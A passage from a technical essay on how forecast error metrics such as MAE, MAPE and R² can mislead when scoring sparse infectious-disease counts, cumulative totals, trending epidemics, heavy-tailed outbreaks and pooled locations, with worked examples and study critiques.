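| RMSE | 2.42 | 2.20 | 2.52 |

"Always 1" is one case further off than "always 0" in each of the eight quiet weeks and one case closer in each of the other four, so its MAE is higher. Its RMSE is lower because of the eight cases in week 12. Forecasting 0 that week adds 64 to the sum of squared errors, while forecasting 1 adds 49. That difference of 15 outweighs the 8 added by false alarms in the quiet weeks. Without week 12, "always 0" would have the better RMSE too.

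"Always 0" is also the best constant forecast under MAE for three of the four Japanese diseases in Huang's panels: EHEC, legionellosis and amebiasis. Its MAE equals the mean count, which is 0.34 for amebiasis. Forecasting the correct mean of 0.34 everywhere gives an MAE of 0.53, so "always 0" looks 36% more accurate even though it never predicts a case. Weighted MAPE and MASE only rescale MAE, so they have the same flaw, according to the textbook chapter.

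Even a model with useful information about each week will forecast zero whenever the chance of a case is below 50% if it reports medians, because the median for such a week is zero. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) studied 12 large pretrained forecasting models on sparse series of purchases, shop sales, taxi pickups and web page views, using 64-period forecast windows that each contained at least one event. Seven of the models report a median as their point forecast. On four of the five datasets, 11% to 54% of those forecasts stayed close to zero for the entire window. Averaging the predicted quantiles instead of taking the middle one made most of these models better at ranking the periods by how likely an event was, so reporting the median had discarded some of their information about when events would happen.

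Medians also don't add up across regions. "Always 0" for each of Japan's 47 prefectures implies zero amebiasis cases nationally, yet the country averages about 16 a week. Forecasts that minimize MAPE have the same problem. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) takes two independent series that follow the same skewed distribution with a mean of 2. The best MAPE forecast is 0.69 for each series, or 1.39 for the pair, but 2.67 for their total. Only the means add up, since the best forecast under squared error is 2 for each series and 4 for the total. A health ministry that wants its regional forecasts to sum to the national one can't also minimize MAPE at both levels.

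### When the metric chooses the model

Few researchers would publish "always 0" as a forecast, but they may fit several models, or several hundred settings of one model, and keep the one with the lowest error. Choosing by MAE favours forecasts closer to the median, however the researcher fitted them. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) observes that people tend to think about the mean and median when fitting a model, and to treat evaluation as neutral.

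Suppose one model always forecasts zero and another identifies weeks with a 40% chance of a ten-case outbreak and a 60% chance of no cases. In those weeks, the second model forecasts the expected number, 4. Its expected MAE is 4.8 cases, compared with 4.0 for the zero forecast, so selecting by MAE discards the only model that predicts any outbreak risk. Selecting by RMSE keeps that model, because its expected RMSE is 4.9 cases, compared with 6.3 for the zero forecast.

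*Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2014) reports the same result in real data, the monthly demand for 2,202 spare parts. The all-zero forecast had a MAE of 0.62 relative to persistence, compared with 0.97 at best for Croston's method, a standard technique for sparse demand that separately tracks how often orders arrive and how large they are. A warehouse that chose its forecast by MAE would therefore stock nothing. On a measure based on squared errors, Croston's method did better, with 0.72 against 0.79 for the all-zero forecast.

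Percentage errors also favour low forecasts when they are used to compare ways of combining forecasts. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compared methods for merging analysts' forecasts of share prices. Methods that always gave a lower figure than the mean or median generally had better percentage errors, while those that always gave a higher figure did better when the error was measured relative to the forecast. On sparse infection data, the equivalent bias favours models that smooth away outbreaks or react to them too weakly.

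*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* examined whether the ranking of methods changes with the measure, and a large empirical study suggested only small discrepancies. That is plausible for series with roughly symmetric errors, where the mean and median nearly coincide. But for a disease whose counts are 78% zeros, the mean and median are far enough apart for the all-zero forecast to win.

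### Log ratios and the underlying mean

Tofallis (2015) warns in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* that MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and that few practitioners know this. He proposes using the logarithm of the accuracy ratio, $\ln(\hat y/y)$, instead. Forecasting half the true count gives a log ratio of −0.69 and forecasting double gives +0.69, so squaring the log ratio penalises them equally, whereas MAPE treats the first as a 50% error and the second as a 100% error. In simulations where errors grew in proportion to the quantity being predicted, the new measure was far better than MAPE at picking the right model.

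Tofallis also proved that a regression fitted by least squares on this measure predicts the geometric mean. For the die this is 3.0, which is below the average of 3.5 but much closer to it than MAPE's 2. The measure is a good replacement for MAPE when counts are large and vary by a constant percentage.

A log-based error breaks down on sparse counts because zero has no logarithm. Analysts can add 1 to both the count and the forecast, but the best constant forecast for the twelve-week example is then 0.48, less than half the mean. Adding 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.18. The best forecast is again biased low, and the size of the bias depends on the arbitrary number added, as with the repairs to MAPE.

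Prestwich and colleagues compare the forecast with the mean of the process that generates demand, rather than with next month's actual demand. A forecast of 0.3 orders therefore has zero error if the true rate is 0.3, whether or not an order arrives, while the "always 0" forecast has an error in every period. In their simulations, this comparison always produced the ranking they considered correct, with Croston's method first, exponential smoothing (a running average weighted towards recent values) second and "always 0" last.

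They chose that ranking in advance, as an axiom based on what practitioners prefer, and judged each metric by whether it agreed. One of their own experiments shows the risk of doing this. They simulated streaky demand, in which each period has either one order or none and repeats the previous period's value 70% of the time. Exponential smoothing had a lower squared error than Croston's method, which they count as a failure of squared error. But recent values do help predict the next one in a streaky series. A forecaster who knew the exact chance of an order each period, 70% or 30%, would always be 0.20 away from the long-run mean of 0.5. Croston's method was 0.09 away on average, so the mean-based measure would rank it above that forecaster. Infections also come in streaks, and a metric for them shouldn't score a forecast worse for responding to recent cases.

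The true mean is also unknown outside a simulation. For the spare parts, Prestwich and colleagues estimated it from the same 24 months that contained the test year. The mean-based measures often gave the "wrong" ranking until the researchers discarded every part whose average demand had changed more than threefold between the two years, which left 2,202 of 8,727 parts. An epidemic forecaster could not reasonably discard the districts where incidence tripled. And if the estimated mean for the twelve-week example is its average, "always 1" has no error under these measures, even in the week when eight people fall ill.

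### Telling the forecaster what to forecast

Gneiting attributes the problem to asking for "a forecast" without specifying which summary of the distribution is wanted, then scoring it with whatever metric is at hand, rather than to absolute error itself. He illustrates this with simulated daily prices of a volatile asset. A statistician who knows the true process forecasts its mean each day, while a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97) and a percentage error about 18 times smaller. Knowing the process does reduce absolute error when the statistician uses that knowledge to forecast the right summary. If told beforehand that absolute error will be the metric, the statistician forecasts the median instead, and the error falls to 0.86, below the pessimist's.

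The remedy is to announce the metric in advance, or to name the summary of the predictive distribution, such as its median or mean, and use a metric that matches it. *From Jumps to Signatures (2026)*, which predicts the time until the next event, matches them by scoring the median by MAE and the mean by squared error. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* also matches them, scoring the median by MAE and weighted MAPE.

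Forecasting the summary that a metric rewards can still be a poor choice. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, recommends starting from the decision, then choosing the summary it requires, the metric and the model, in that order. A hospital that has to budget for a year's treatments needs the expected number, so it should use squared error. One that wants enough antitoxin for 95% of weeks needs a high quantile. The median of a sparse count shows only whether a case is more likely than not, and it is hard to think of any public health decision that depends on the median of order −1. Gneiting also advises organisations to reconsider percentage error because it encourages severe underforecasting.

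Where convention still requires MAE or MAPE, Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, advises reporting the bias as well. In the twelve-week example, the bias shows that "always 0" is too low by an average of one case per week, which is the entire caseload. Bias doesn't reveal a problem with "always 1", because its errors cancel out exactly. A single number also can't describe the tail. In Kolassa's example, a Poisson and a negative binomial distribution with the same mean (0.4) and median (0) have the same best forecasts under squared and absolute error, but a count above 3 is 34 times more likely under the negative binomial. Distinguishing the two requires a score for the whole distribution.

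## Why can R² be high on a trending epidemic when the forecast adds nothing?

R² doesn't favor low forecasts the way MAPE and MAE do. In the twelve-week example, "always 0" has an R² of −0.21. But R² compares a forecast with a flat line at the mean of the test period. When cases rise or fall for weeks, that line is a very poor guess, so beating it takes hardly any knowledge.

Suppose weekly cases rise by 10 each week, from 10 in the first week of the test period to 300 in the thirtieth. Predicting the mean, 155, would be off by 145 cases in the first and last weeks. A forecaster who repeats last week's count never allows for the epidemic's growth and is always 10 cases too low, but still has an R² of 0.987.

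### Persistence on a straight line

The same calculation works for any straight line. Let the count rise by $b$ in each of $n$ periods. A persistence forecast for $h$ periods ahead repeats the count from $h$ periods earlier, so every error equals $bh$ and the mean squared error is $b^2h^2$. The variance of $n$ equally spaced values is $b^2(n^2-1)/12$. Therefore

$$R^2=1-\frac{b^2h^2}{b^2(n^2-1)/12}=1-\frac{12h^2}{n^2-1}.$$

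The slope cancels out, so a steeply rising epidemic and a barely rising one give the same R². R² depends only on the forecast horizon and the length of the test period.

| Length of test period | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | 7 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 0.92 | −0.34 | −3.11 |
| 30 weeks | 0.987 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| 52 weeks | 0.996 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 104 weeks | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

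All the forecasts in a column have the same error in cases. Seven weeks ahead, the persistence forecast is 70 cases too low in every week of the example, whether the test lasts 30 weeks or two years. Its R² rises from 0.35 to 0.95 only because counts that climb for longer spread further from their mean.

Stock prices show the effect in an extreme form. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, which rose from about 4,500 to over 6,000 points in their test period. A persistence forecast, which repeats today's level, had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual level and an RMSE of 53.2 points. Five linear regressions and six single-layer neural networks had correlations of 0.9969 to 0.9972 and slightly larger errors, from 54.1 to 56.8 points. Without the persistence result,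 a reader would probably think a correlation of 0.997 meant the model was very good. Sitaula and Opitz note that on such a series any forecast close to the previous level will usually have a correlation above 0.99.

A chart can mislead in the same way. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that a persistence forecast, updated at every step, looks very convincing when plotted over the observations. It traces the same curve slightly later, and readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines rather than the vertical gap, which is the error. The paper suggests a scatter plot of observed values against forecasts instead. That helps when the series jumps about, but much less on a long climb, where the points lie close to the diagonal anyway. In the 30-week example, every point is 10 cases away from the diagonal on a plot that spans 290.

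### Series that rise and fall

Persistence can also have a high R² without a lasting trend, as long as neighbouring counts are similar. The measure of similarity is the autocorrelation $\rho$, the correlation between counts that are $h$ periods apart. Suppose the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance $\sigma^2$ and its autocorrelations don't change over time. The expected squared error of persistence is then

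$$E\left[(y_t-y_{t-h})^2\right]=\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2=2(1-\rho)\sigma^2,$$

and dividing by the variance gives

$$R^2=1-2(1-\rho)=2\rho-1.$$

Persistence beats the flat line only if the autocorrelation is above one half. For a smooth seasonal wave that repeats every 52 weeks, the autocorrelation is 0.993 one week ahead, so persistence has an R² of 0.985. Four weeks ahead, its R² is still 0.77. Thirteen weeks ahead, a quarter of the way through the cycle, the autocorrelation is zero and the R² is −1.

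A forecaster who knows the long-run mean can improve on persistence by predicting a value between the last count and the mean. The best such forecast is the mean plus $\rho$ times the last count's deviation from the mean. Its squared error is $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, so its R² is $\rho^2$. This squared error is lower than that of persistence by a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$.

| Autocorrelation at the horizon | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
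|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of persistence | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| R² of the improved forecast | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Skill against persistence (squared error) | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 40% |

R² falls from left to right while the skill rises. Where R² is 0.90, knowing the mean barely improves the forecast, because the last count already contains nearly all the information needed. Where R² is 0.25, knowing the mean removes a quarter of the squared error. A high R² at a short horizon therefore mostly reflects how the disease behaves.

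### Influenza in Jiangxi

The influenza study *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China*, published in September 2026, allows this comparison on real data because it scores persistence on the same days as its models. It tested whether online prescriptions for antiviral drugs help predict reported influenza. Using daily data from 2022 to 2024, it compared six models, each with three sets of inputs: past influenza cases alone; those cases plus the number of people buying prescribed antivirals through an online platform; and all of these plus web searches, temperature and nitrogen dioxide levels. The models were trained on data from 2022 and 2023, then forecast 2024 from one to 14 days ahead using only information available on each forecast date.

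The province of about 45 million people averaged 0.64 cases per 100,000 a day, or nearly 300 cases, so these counts aren't sparse. They change little from one day to the next. One day ahead, persistence had an R² of 0.948, within the models' range of 0.925 to 0.961.

Since every forecast covers the same days, the variance in the denominator is the same for all of them, and R² converts directly into skill against persistence:

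$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{1-R^2_{\text{model}}}{1-R^2_{\text{persistence}}}.$$

For the best model this is 1 − 0.039/0.052 = 0.25, or 25% less squared error than persistence. For the worst it is 1 − 0.075/0.052 = −0.44, or 44% more. The models ranged from moderately useful to clearly worse than copying yesterday's figure, but judged by R² alone they would all look excellent and nearly the same. *HydroNets* (2020), which models river flow, reports this skill as "R²-persist", because on large rivers the current reading is a much stronger baseline than the average.

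At longer horizons, R² is lower but the models improve more on persistence. Averaged over all 14 horizons, persistence had an R² of 0.642 and the two best configurations had 0.766, a skill of 35%. At 14 days, the best R² was 0.551. If persistence declined roughly linearly from 0.948, its average implies an R² of about 0.34 at 14 days, which would put the best model's skill at around 32%. An R² of 0.551 at two weeks therefore probably reflects more forecasting ability than 0.961 at one day.

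Most of that ability came from past cases. A regression without outside data had an average R² of 0.748, or 30% skill. Adding the four outside sources raised its skill to 35% and reduced its RMSE at 14 days by 6.2%. Outside data generally made forecasts worse for three of the other models.

The Jiangxi figures also show how much R² depends on the test year. At 14 days, one of the two best configurations had an RMSE of 0.318 cases per 100,000 and an R² of 0.510, which implies that incidence in 2024 had a standard deviation of about 0.45. Over all three years, the standard deviation was 1.09. If incidence in the test year had varied that much, the same errors would have given an R² of 0.91.

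### Other quantities called R²

So far, R² has meant out-of-sample R², which is calculated from forecasts of new data, as in *Fast, effective, and coherent time series modeling using the sparsity-ranked lasso* (2022). Other papers use R² for the squared correlation between forecasts and observations, or for the fit to the training data, and either of these can be close to 1 even when the forecasts are bad.

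Correlation measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship, regardless of their levels and scales. If the observed counts are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the forecasts are 100, 200, 300 and 400, the squared correlation is 1, although every forecast is ten times too high. The out-of-sample R² is −485. Forecasts of 40, 30, 20 and 10, which fall while the epidemic grows, have a correlation of −1 with the observed counts, so their squared correlation is also 1. Their out-of-sample R² is −3.

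An identity connects the two quantities. Let $r$ be the correlation, $s_f$ and $s_y$ the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations, and $B$ the average forecast error. Then

$$R^2=r^2-\left(r-\frac{s_f}{s_y}\right)^2-\left(\frac{B}{s_y}\right)^2.$$

The squared correlation is thus an upper limit on R². It is the R² that the forecasts would have had if someone had rescaled and shifted them to fit the results as closely as possible after seeing them. The middle term penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the last term penalizes bias.

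The Jiangxi study illustrates the difference. It forecast the antiviral purchase rate from past purchase rates and compared the forecast with influenza cases. The correlation was 0.947 one day ahead, so the squared correlation was 0.90. But the forecast was of a purchase rate, which would have to be converted to a different scale to give a number of influenza cases. The study fairly presents the correlation only as a measure of agreement in timing, and adds that shared seasonality may explain part of it.

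The meaning of R² is less clear in *Prediction and analysis of COVID-19 daily new cases and cumulative cases* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022). The study fitted models to 579 days of data from the United States, Brazil and India and forecast the next 30 days, in December 2021. For the US cumulative total, an ARIMA model had an RMSE of about 1,150,000 cases and an R² of 0.972. The Prophet model had a smaller RMSE, about 983,000, but an R² of 0.084. Out-of-sample R² would be higher for the model with the smaller RMSE. A note to the results table mentions the correlation coefficient, so the reported R² is very likely a squared correlation.

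In-sample R² has a different weakness, because adding a variable to a least-squares regression never lowers it, even if the variable is random noise. A large drop in R² from training to test data is therefore a common sign of overfitting, in which the model fits noise in the training data. In Wang and colleagues' results for daily US cases, a seasonal ARIMA model's R² fell from 0.942 to 0.376 and its RMSE rose from about 14,900 to 100,000, so the forecasts were much worse than the fit. The arrival of the Omicron variant may be as much to blame as overfitting.

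For India, the same kind of model's R² fell even further, from 0.997 on the training data to 0.254 in December 2021, although its RMSE improved from 5,808 cases to 1,649. The training data included a wave that reached 414,000 cases in one day, and following the outline of such a wave is enough for an R² near 1. December 2021 was quiet, with little variation for a model to explain.

### Cumulative totals

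A cumulative total is the number of cases since the start of an outbreak or of record-keeping. It falls only when the data are corrected, so it always trends upward. Forecasting a cumulative total is therefore the easiest way to get a high R².

To forecast the cumulative total one week ahead, a forecaster adds the expected number of new cases to last week's total. If the forecast of new cases is three too low, so is the forecast of the total. The MAE and RMSE are therefore identical for both series. But for the total, MAPE divides the error by all the cases recorded to date, and R² divides the squared error by the variance of a rising curve.

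Suppose the district in the twelve-week example had 200 cases before the first week. Its total then rises from 200 to 212, with most of the increase in the last week.

| | "Always 0" | "Always 1" | Persistence of weekly counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, weekly counts or totals | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| R², weekly counts | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| R², totals | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| MAPE, totals | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

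The "always 0" forecast misses all 12 cases, including the eight in the outbreak, but its MAPE on the totals is 0.5%. With 2,000 earlier cases instead of 200, this would be 0.05%. The earlier cases don't affect R², because adding a constant to every total doesn't change the errors or the variance. R² is higher for the totals because their variance is 9.7, twice that of the weekly counts.

A longer test period makes the contrast much greater. For a prefecture with Poisson counts and the amebiasis mean of 0.34 cases a week, "always 0" would have an R² over a year of about −0.34 on the weekly counts and about 0.98 on the cumulative totals. A health department would learn nothing from this forecast, because it only repeats the last known total.

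Moving averages also inflate R², though on a smaller scale. Suppose daily counts are independent and unpredictable, and a researcher forecasts tomorrow's seven-day average. Six of the seven days are already known. Filling in the mean for the missing day gives an R² of 6/7, or 0.86, and repeating today's average gives 5/7, or 0.71. Using the mean to forecast the daily counts themselves would give an R² of zero. Sitaula and Opitz describe a similar practice in finance, where researchers smooth the test prices before comparing them with the forecasts. They estimate that this can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 index points without improving the forecasts.

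Wang and colleagues forecast both daily new cases and total cases for the same countries and the same 30 days, so their results show how large the difference can be in practice. The table gives results from the seasonal ARIMA model for daily new cases and the ARIMA model for totals. Their printed MAPEs appear to be sums of 30 daily ratios. For the US total, the average error of 904,000 cases is nearly 2% of the total, but the printed figure is 0.530. The percentages below are the printed figures divided by 30.

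| | Squared correlation, daily cases | Squared correlation, totals | MAPE, daily cases | MAPE, totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.376 | 0.972 | 33% | 1.8% |
| Brazil | 0.277 | 0.949 | 62% | 0.17% |
| India | 0.254 | 0.999 | 11% | 0.03% |

The models differ between the two series, so the table isn't a perfectly controlled comparison. The forecasts also reach up to 30 days ahead, so errors in new cases add up in the total. The totals still score far better. Wang and colleagues say the R² for totals is close to 1 because the values are so large, in the tens of millions. Size does explain the tiny percentage errors, but the squared correlation is high because almost any steadily rising forecast correlates strongly with a steadily rising total.

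Their Prophet forecast of India's cumulative case total was poor despite a squared correlation of 0.880. Its RMSE was about 390,000 cases. The errors on daily cases imply that India was reporting roughly 8,700 new cases a day. A total that rises by that amount for 30 days has a standard deviation of about 75,000, so the forecast's out-of-sample R² would be roughly −26. Repeating the last known total all month would have had an RMSE of about 150,000, less than half the forecast's.

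Cumulative totals are more stable than daily counts mostly because they include old cases, which don't need to be forecast. Totals do help with reporting delays, which are a real problem, because a case reported on Tuesday instead of Monday hardly changes them. Ali, Khan and colleagues (2020) used totals in *Forecasting COVID-19 in Pakistan* because delays made the daily figures irregular, and they expected the more stable cumulative curve to give more reliable estimates.

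In their own results, forecasting with the historical mean gave an RMSE of 53,559 cases, repeating the previous day's cumulative total (persistence) gave 2,510, and a seasonal ARIMA model gave 414. These correspond to an R² of 0.998 for persistence and 0.9999 for the ARIMA model. The ARIMA model's RMSE was 84% lower than that of persistence, but persistence is a weak baseline here because it amounts to forecasting no new cases, in a country that had recorded nearly 193,000 in four months. Holt's linear trend method, which simply extends recent growth, had an RMSE of 423, so the ARIMA model improved on it by only 2%.

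### Fitting models to cumulative data

Fitting a model to cumulative totals causes further harm. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested this on simulated epidemics, for which they knew the true parameter values. They generated 500 datasets of 39 weeks at each of three levels of measurement noise. They fitted a deterministic transmission model, which allows no chance variation in the spread of the disease, to each dataset twice, once using the weekly counts and once using the totals. From each fit they estimated the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible.

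On average, both versions gave a fairly accurate reproduction number, but the 99% confidence intervals from the totals were much narrower. Only about 25% of them contained the true value, when about 99% should have.

The fitting method treats measurement errors as independent. That is plausible for weekly counts but not for cumulative totals, where an overcount of five cases in week 3 carries into every later week. As a result, 39 totals contain much less independent information than the method assumes. Adding up the counts also smooths them, so the curve passes very close to the data and the model appears to explain them with hardly any measurement noise. A good fit to a cumulative curve is therefore poor evidence that the model is right.

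King and colleagues then turned to the Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, using weekly reports up to the start of October 2014. The true reproduction numbers were unknown, but fitting to cumulative totals again gave narrower intervals. For Sierra Leone, a deterministic model fitted to these totals also gave a much narrower range of forecasts than a model with random transmission fitted to weekly counts. The difference comes partly from leaving out randomness and partly from using totals. King and colleagues advise researchers never to fit models to cumulative data.

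*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling studies of the same epidemic. Among the 16 country-level estimates of the basic reproduction number that had 95% intervals, the median interval was about 85% narrower for models that used totals than for other models. This agrees in direction with the simulations, but the comparison rests on only 11 models from five papers against five models from three, and those papers differed in other ways too. The review also compared 22 forecasts of total cases with the numbers later reported. All 22 assumed no new control measures, and 18 were too high.

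### The case for R²

Chicco et al. make a good argument for R² that applies to sparse counts. In one of their examples, the true values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 1 every time. Its symmetric MAPE is 88% when rescaled so that 100% is perfect. Its R² is −0.35, which correctly reflects the model's failure to distinguish between cases. A constant forecast can't score above zero on R², which is an advantage over MAE and most versions of MAPE for a series with many zeros.

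Their claim that an R² of 0.8 always indicates a very good model is harder to accept. They tested their views on the health records of 615 people in a hepatitis dataset and 2,111 in an obesity dataset, shuffling the records before each split into training and test data. The mean is a sensible baseline for shuffled records, because one patient's result doesn't help predict the next. The claim fails for an epidemic curve because its counts are ordered in time, so the previous count can be a better baseline than the mean.

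In one of Chicco et al.'s artificial examples, the true values run from 1 to 100 in a straight line. A model that predicts 0 for the first ten values and gets the other 90 exactly right has an R² of 0.995. If the ten zeros come in the middle, R² is 0.63, and if they come at the end, it is −0.10. Chicco et al. reasonably regard this as correct, since missing a large value is a bigger error. But by the formula above, persistence on the same line has an R² of 0.9988 even though it gets no value right. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that R² is high only if a model predicts most of the values correctly.

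The Minimize Regret blog post *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric* offers a more cautious defence. It points out that nobody could have used the mean of the test period as a baseline, because it depends on future data. That mean has no bias and gives the exact total for the period. In the post's example, a well-known series of monthly airline passenger numbers, forecasting the last year with the mean of all earlier years gives an R² of −8.24, while repeating the previous year's monthly values gives 0.54. Passenger numbers had grown for years, so the earlier mean was far too low, whereas the test mean was by definition at the right level.

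This makes a high R² hard to reach when the counts in the test period vary around a stable level, but easy when they move steadily away from that level, as they do in a long epidemic wave. According to the post, another baseline may be better, such as last year's values for a strongly seasonal series.

The fixed threshold of 0.8 is misleading in the other direction for sparse counts. Suppose a forecaster knew the exact expected number of cases for every prefecture and week, and the counts followed Poisson distributions around those numbers. The mean squared error would then be the average Poisson variance, which equals the overall mean $\mu$. The highest R² that anyone could expect is therefore

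$$R^2_{\max}=1-\frac{\mu}{V}.$$

For amebiasis in Japan, the variance is only 1.2 times the mean, so the limit is about 0.17. For legionellosis, the ratio is 1.6 and the limit is about 0.38. Persistence does much worse because both the last count and the next one contain random noise. Its limit is $1-2\mu/V$, or about −0.67 for amebiasis and −0.25 for legionellosis.

Even a perfect forecast of weekly amebiasis cases would thus have an R² so low that most readers would dismiss it, while copying the last cumulative total could give an R² of 0.98. If a study of such a sparse disease reports an R² of 0.9, the first thing to check is whether the researchers scored weekly counts or instead used totals, moving averages or sums over larger areas. The limit on R² is much higher for syphilis, about 0.87, but largely because Tokyo has far more cases than most other prefectures.

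## What does R² measure when a few outbreaks or large cities dominate the data?

R² is based on squared differences, so the largest counts get most of the weight. In the twelve-week example, the mean is one case per week. The eight weeks without cases contribute 8 units of squared variation in total, the week with two cases contributes 1, and the weeks with one case contribute nothing. Week 12, with eight cases, contributes 49 of the 58 units.

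R² here depends almost entirely on the forecast for week 12. A forecast of eight cases in that week and zero in every other week misses all three smaller clusters, but its R² is 1 − 6/58, or 0.90. A forecast that predicts no cases in week 12 but gets the other 11 weeks exactly right has an R² of 1 − 64/58, or −0.10.

If all the cases in a series of $n$ weeks fall in one week, that week supplies a share $1-1/n$ of the squared variation around the mean, whatever the outbreak's size. For a year of weekly data, the share is 98%. A forecast of half the outbreak's size in that week and zero in every other week then has an R² of about 0.75.

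Real panels are less extreme, but one count can still account for much of the variation. In Huang's EHEC data, the count of 216, one of roughly 32,000 prefecture-weeks, accounts for about 12% of the squared variation. In an otherwise typical one-year test period, it would account for about two thirds, even with all 47 prefectures included.

### How one more outbreak can reverse a ranking

Suppose the district in the example reports 30 cases in a thirteenth week. The forecaster who caught the outbreak in week 12 predicts zero this time, while persistence predicts 8.

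| | R², 12 weeks | R², 13 weeks | RMSE, 12 weeks | RMSE, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cases in week 12, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Persistence | −0.31 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

One extra week turns the better forecast into the worse one on both measures. A longer test period would help, but sparse counts need a very long one. For $n$ independent counts, the standard error of the estimated variance is roughly $\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/n}$ times the true variance, where the kurtosis $\kappa$ measures how heavy the tails are. For a normal distribution $\kappa$ is 3, so a year of weekly data gives a standard error of 20% of the true variance. For a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 5, close to the values in the example, $\kappa$ is about 27 and the standard error is 71%, so it would take 13 years of weekly data to match the precision of one year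 of normally distributed data.

Suppose the chance of a count of at least $y$ falls in proportion to $y^{-\alpha}$ for large $y$. A smaller tail exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if $\alpha$ is above 1, and the variance is finite only if $\alpha$ is above 2. Any finite sample has a finite variance, but if the true variance is infinite, the sample variance keeps jumping upwards as new record-high counts arrive, no matter how much data we collect.

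*Studentized inference in randomized experiments when a few units dominate the outcome* (2026) proves that, in that case, the largest observation's share of the sum of squares stays random, between 0 and 1, as the data grow, instead of shrinking towards zero. For independent counts, the formula for this limit implies an average share of at least $1-\alpha/2$. With an exponent of $\alpha = 1.5$, the largest count would on average supply at least a quarter of the sum of squares, whether the record covered ten years or a thousand. With exponents between 2 and 4, the variance exists, but *Financial Connectedness* (2026), which studies shares of variance in finance, shows that estimates of such shares can converge more slowly than usual.

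In *A Note on the Coefficient of Determination in Models with Infinite Variance*, Kurz-Kim and Loretan derived how the R² of a fitted regression behaves in large samples. If the signal and the noise are equally strong and both have finite variance, R² approaches 0.5 as the sample grows. If both have infinite variance, with the same tail exponent below 2, the median R² is still 0.5, but R² does not converge to a single value, and its probability density is infinite at 0 and at 1. By their formula, with an exponent of 1.5, about 7% of very large samples would have an R² above 0.9 and about 7% would have one below 0.1. With an exponent of 1.2, both shares rise to 14%. These samples all come from the same process, and their R² depends on whether the few largest values happen to occur in the signal or in the noise.

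When only the noise has infinite variance, the true R² is zero, but the R² computed from a small sample may be far higher. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) shows a simulated regression of this kind with an R² of 0.985.

### Measles in North Rhine-Westphalia

Infection counts may have tails this heavy. Goto and Bernard (2026), in *Parametric Generalized Spectrum for Heavy-Tailed Time Series*, analysed 646 weekly measles counts from North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, from January 2001 to May 2013. A Hill plot, which estimates the tail exponent from the largest observations, suggested that even the mean might be infinite. They fitted a model in which each case has a 56% chance of carrying over into the next week's count and new cases follow a heavy-tailed distribution. The estimated tail exponent was 0.364, which makes a week with at least 1,000 cases about 43% as likely as a week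 with at least 100.

If the model were exactly right, R² would not estimate a stable quantity. Its baseline, the mean of the test data, would keep rising as the test period grew. Every forecast would have infinite expected squared error and infinite expected absolute error, so switching to MAE wouldn't help. On average, the largest outbreak would account for more than 80% of the sum of squares.

The model can't be exactly right, though, because the state's population limits the number of cases, so the mean and variance must be finite. The fitted parameters also imply at least 1,000 cases in about 8% of weeks, whereas the state's worst two-week period between 2005 and 2018 had 304, according to Lu and Meyer. Goto and Bernard's test didn't reject the model (p = 0.27), but in their simulations with 300 weeks of data, the same test detected a wrong model only 66% of the time. The measles data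 are better evidence for a weaker conclusion, that 12 years of counts are too few to estimate the variance precisely.

Goto and Bernard nevertheless rank forecasts by mean squared error. Over the last 246 weeks, their model scores 9.96, against 22.5 to 49.1 for four forecasts from Poisson and negative binomial models. The gap between their model and the next best adds up to about 3,100 squared cases over those weeks. A single week in which their forecast was exact and the other was off by 56 cases would account for all of it. Recalculating the scores without the largest outbreak would show whether their model is also more accurate in ordinary weeks.

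### Pooling a city and a town

Large places affect R² much as large outbreaks do. Many studies calculate a single R² from all locations together, so the baseline is the same constant value for every place.

Suppose a city averages 100 cases a week and a town averages 1. Both have Poisson counts, and the averages never change, so nobody can predict which weeks will be worse than others. A forecaster predicts 100 for the city and 1 for the town every week. Over a long test period, the pooled variance $V$ splits into the average variance within places, $W$, and the variance between their means, $B$:

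$$V=W+B,\qquad W=\frac{100+1}{2}=50.5,\qquad B=\left(\frac{100-1}{2}\right)^2=2450.25.$$

The forecaster's mean squared error is $W$, because the only errors are the random variation within each place. Therefore

$$R^2=1-\frac{W}{W+B}=\frac{B}{W+B}=\frac{2450.25}{2500.75}=0.98.$$

The forecast contains no information about timing, but its R² is 0.98 because it reflects that the city is bigger than the town. The next table compares this forecast with three others that also never change.

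| Forecast for city and town | Pooled R² | R², city | R², town |
|---|---|---|---|
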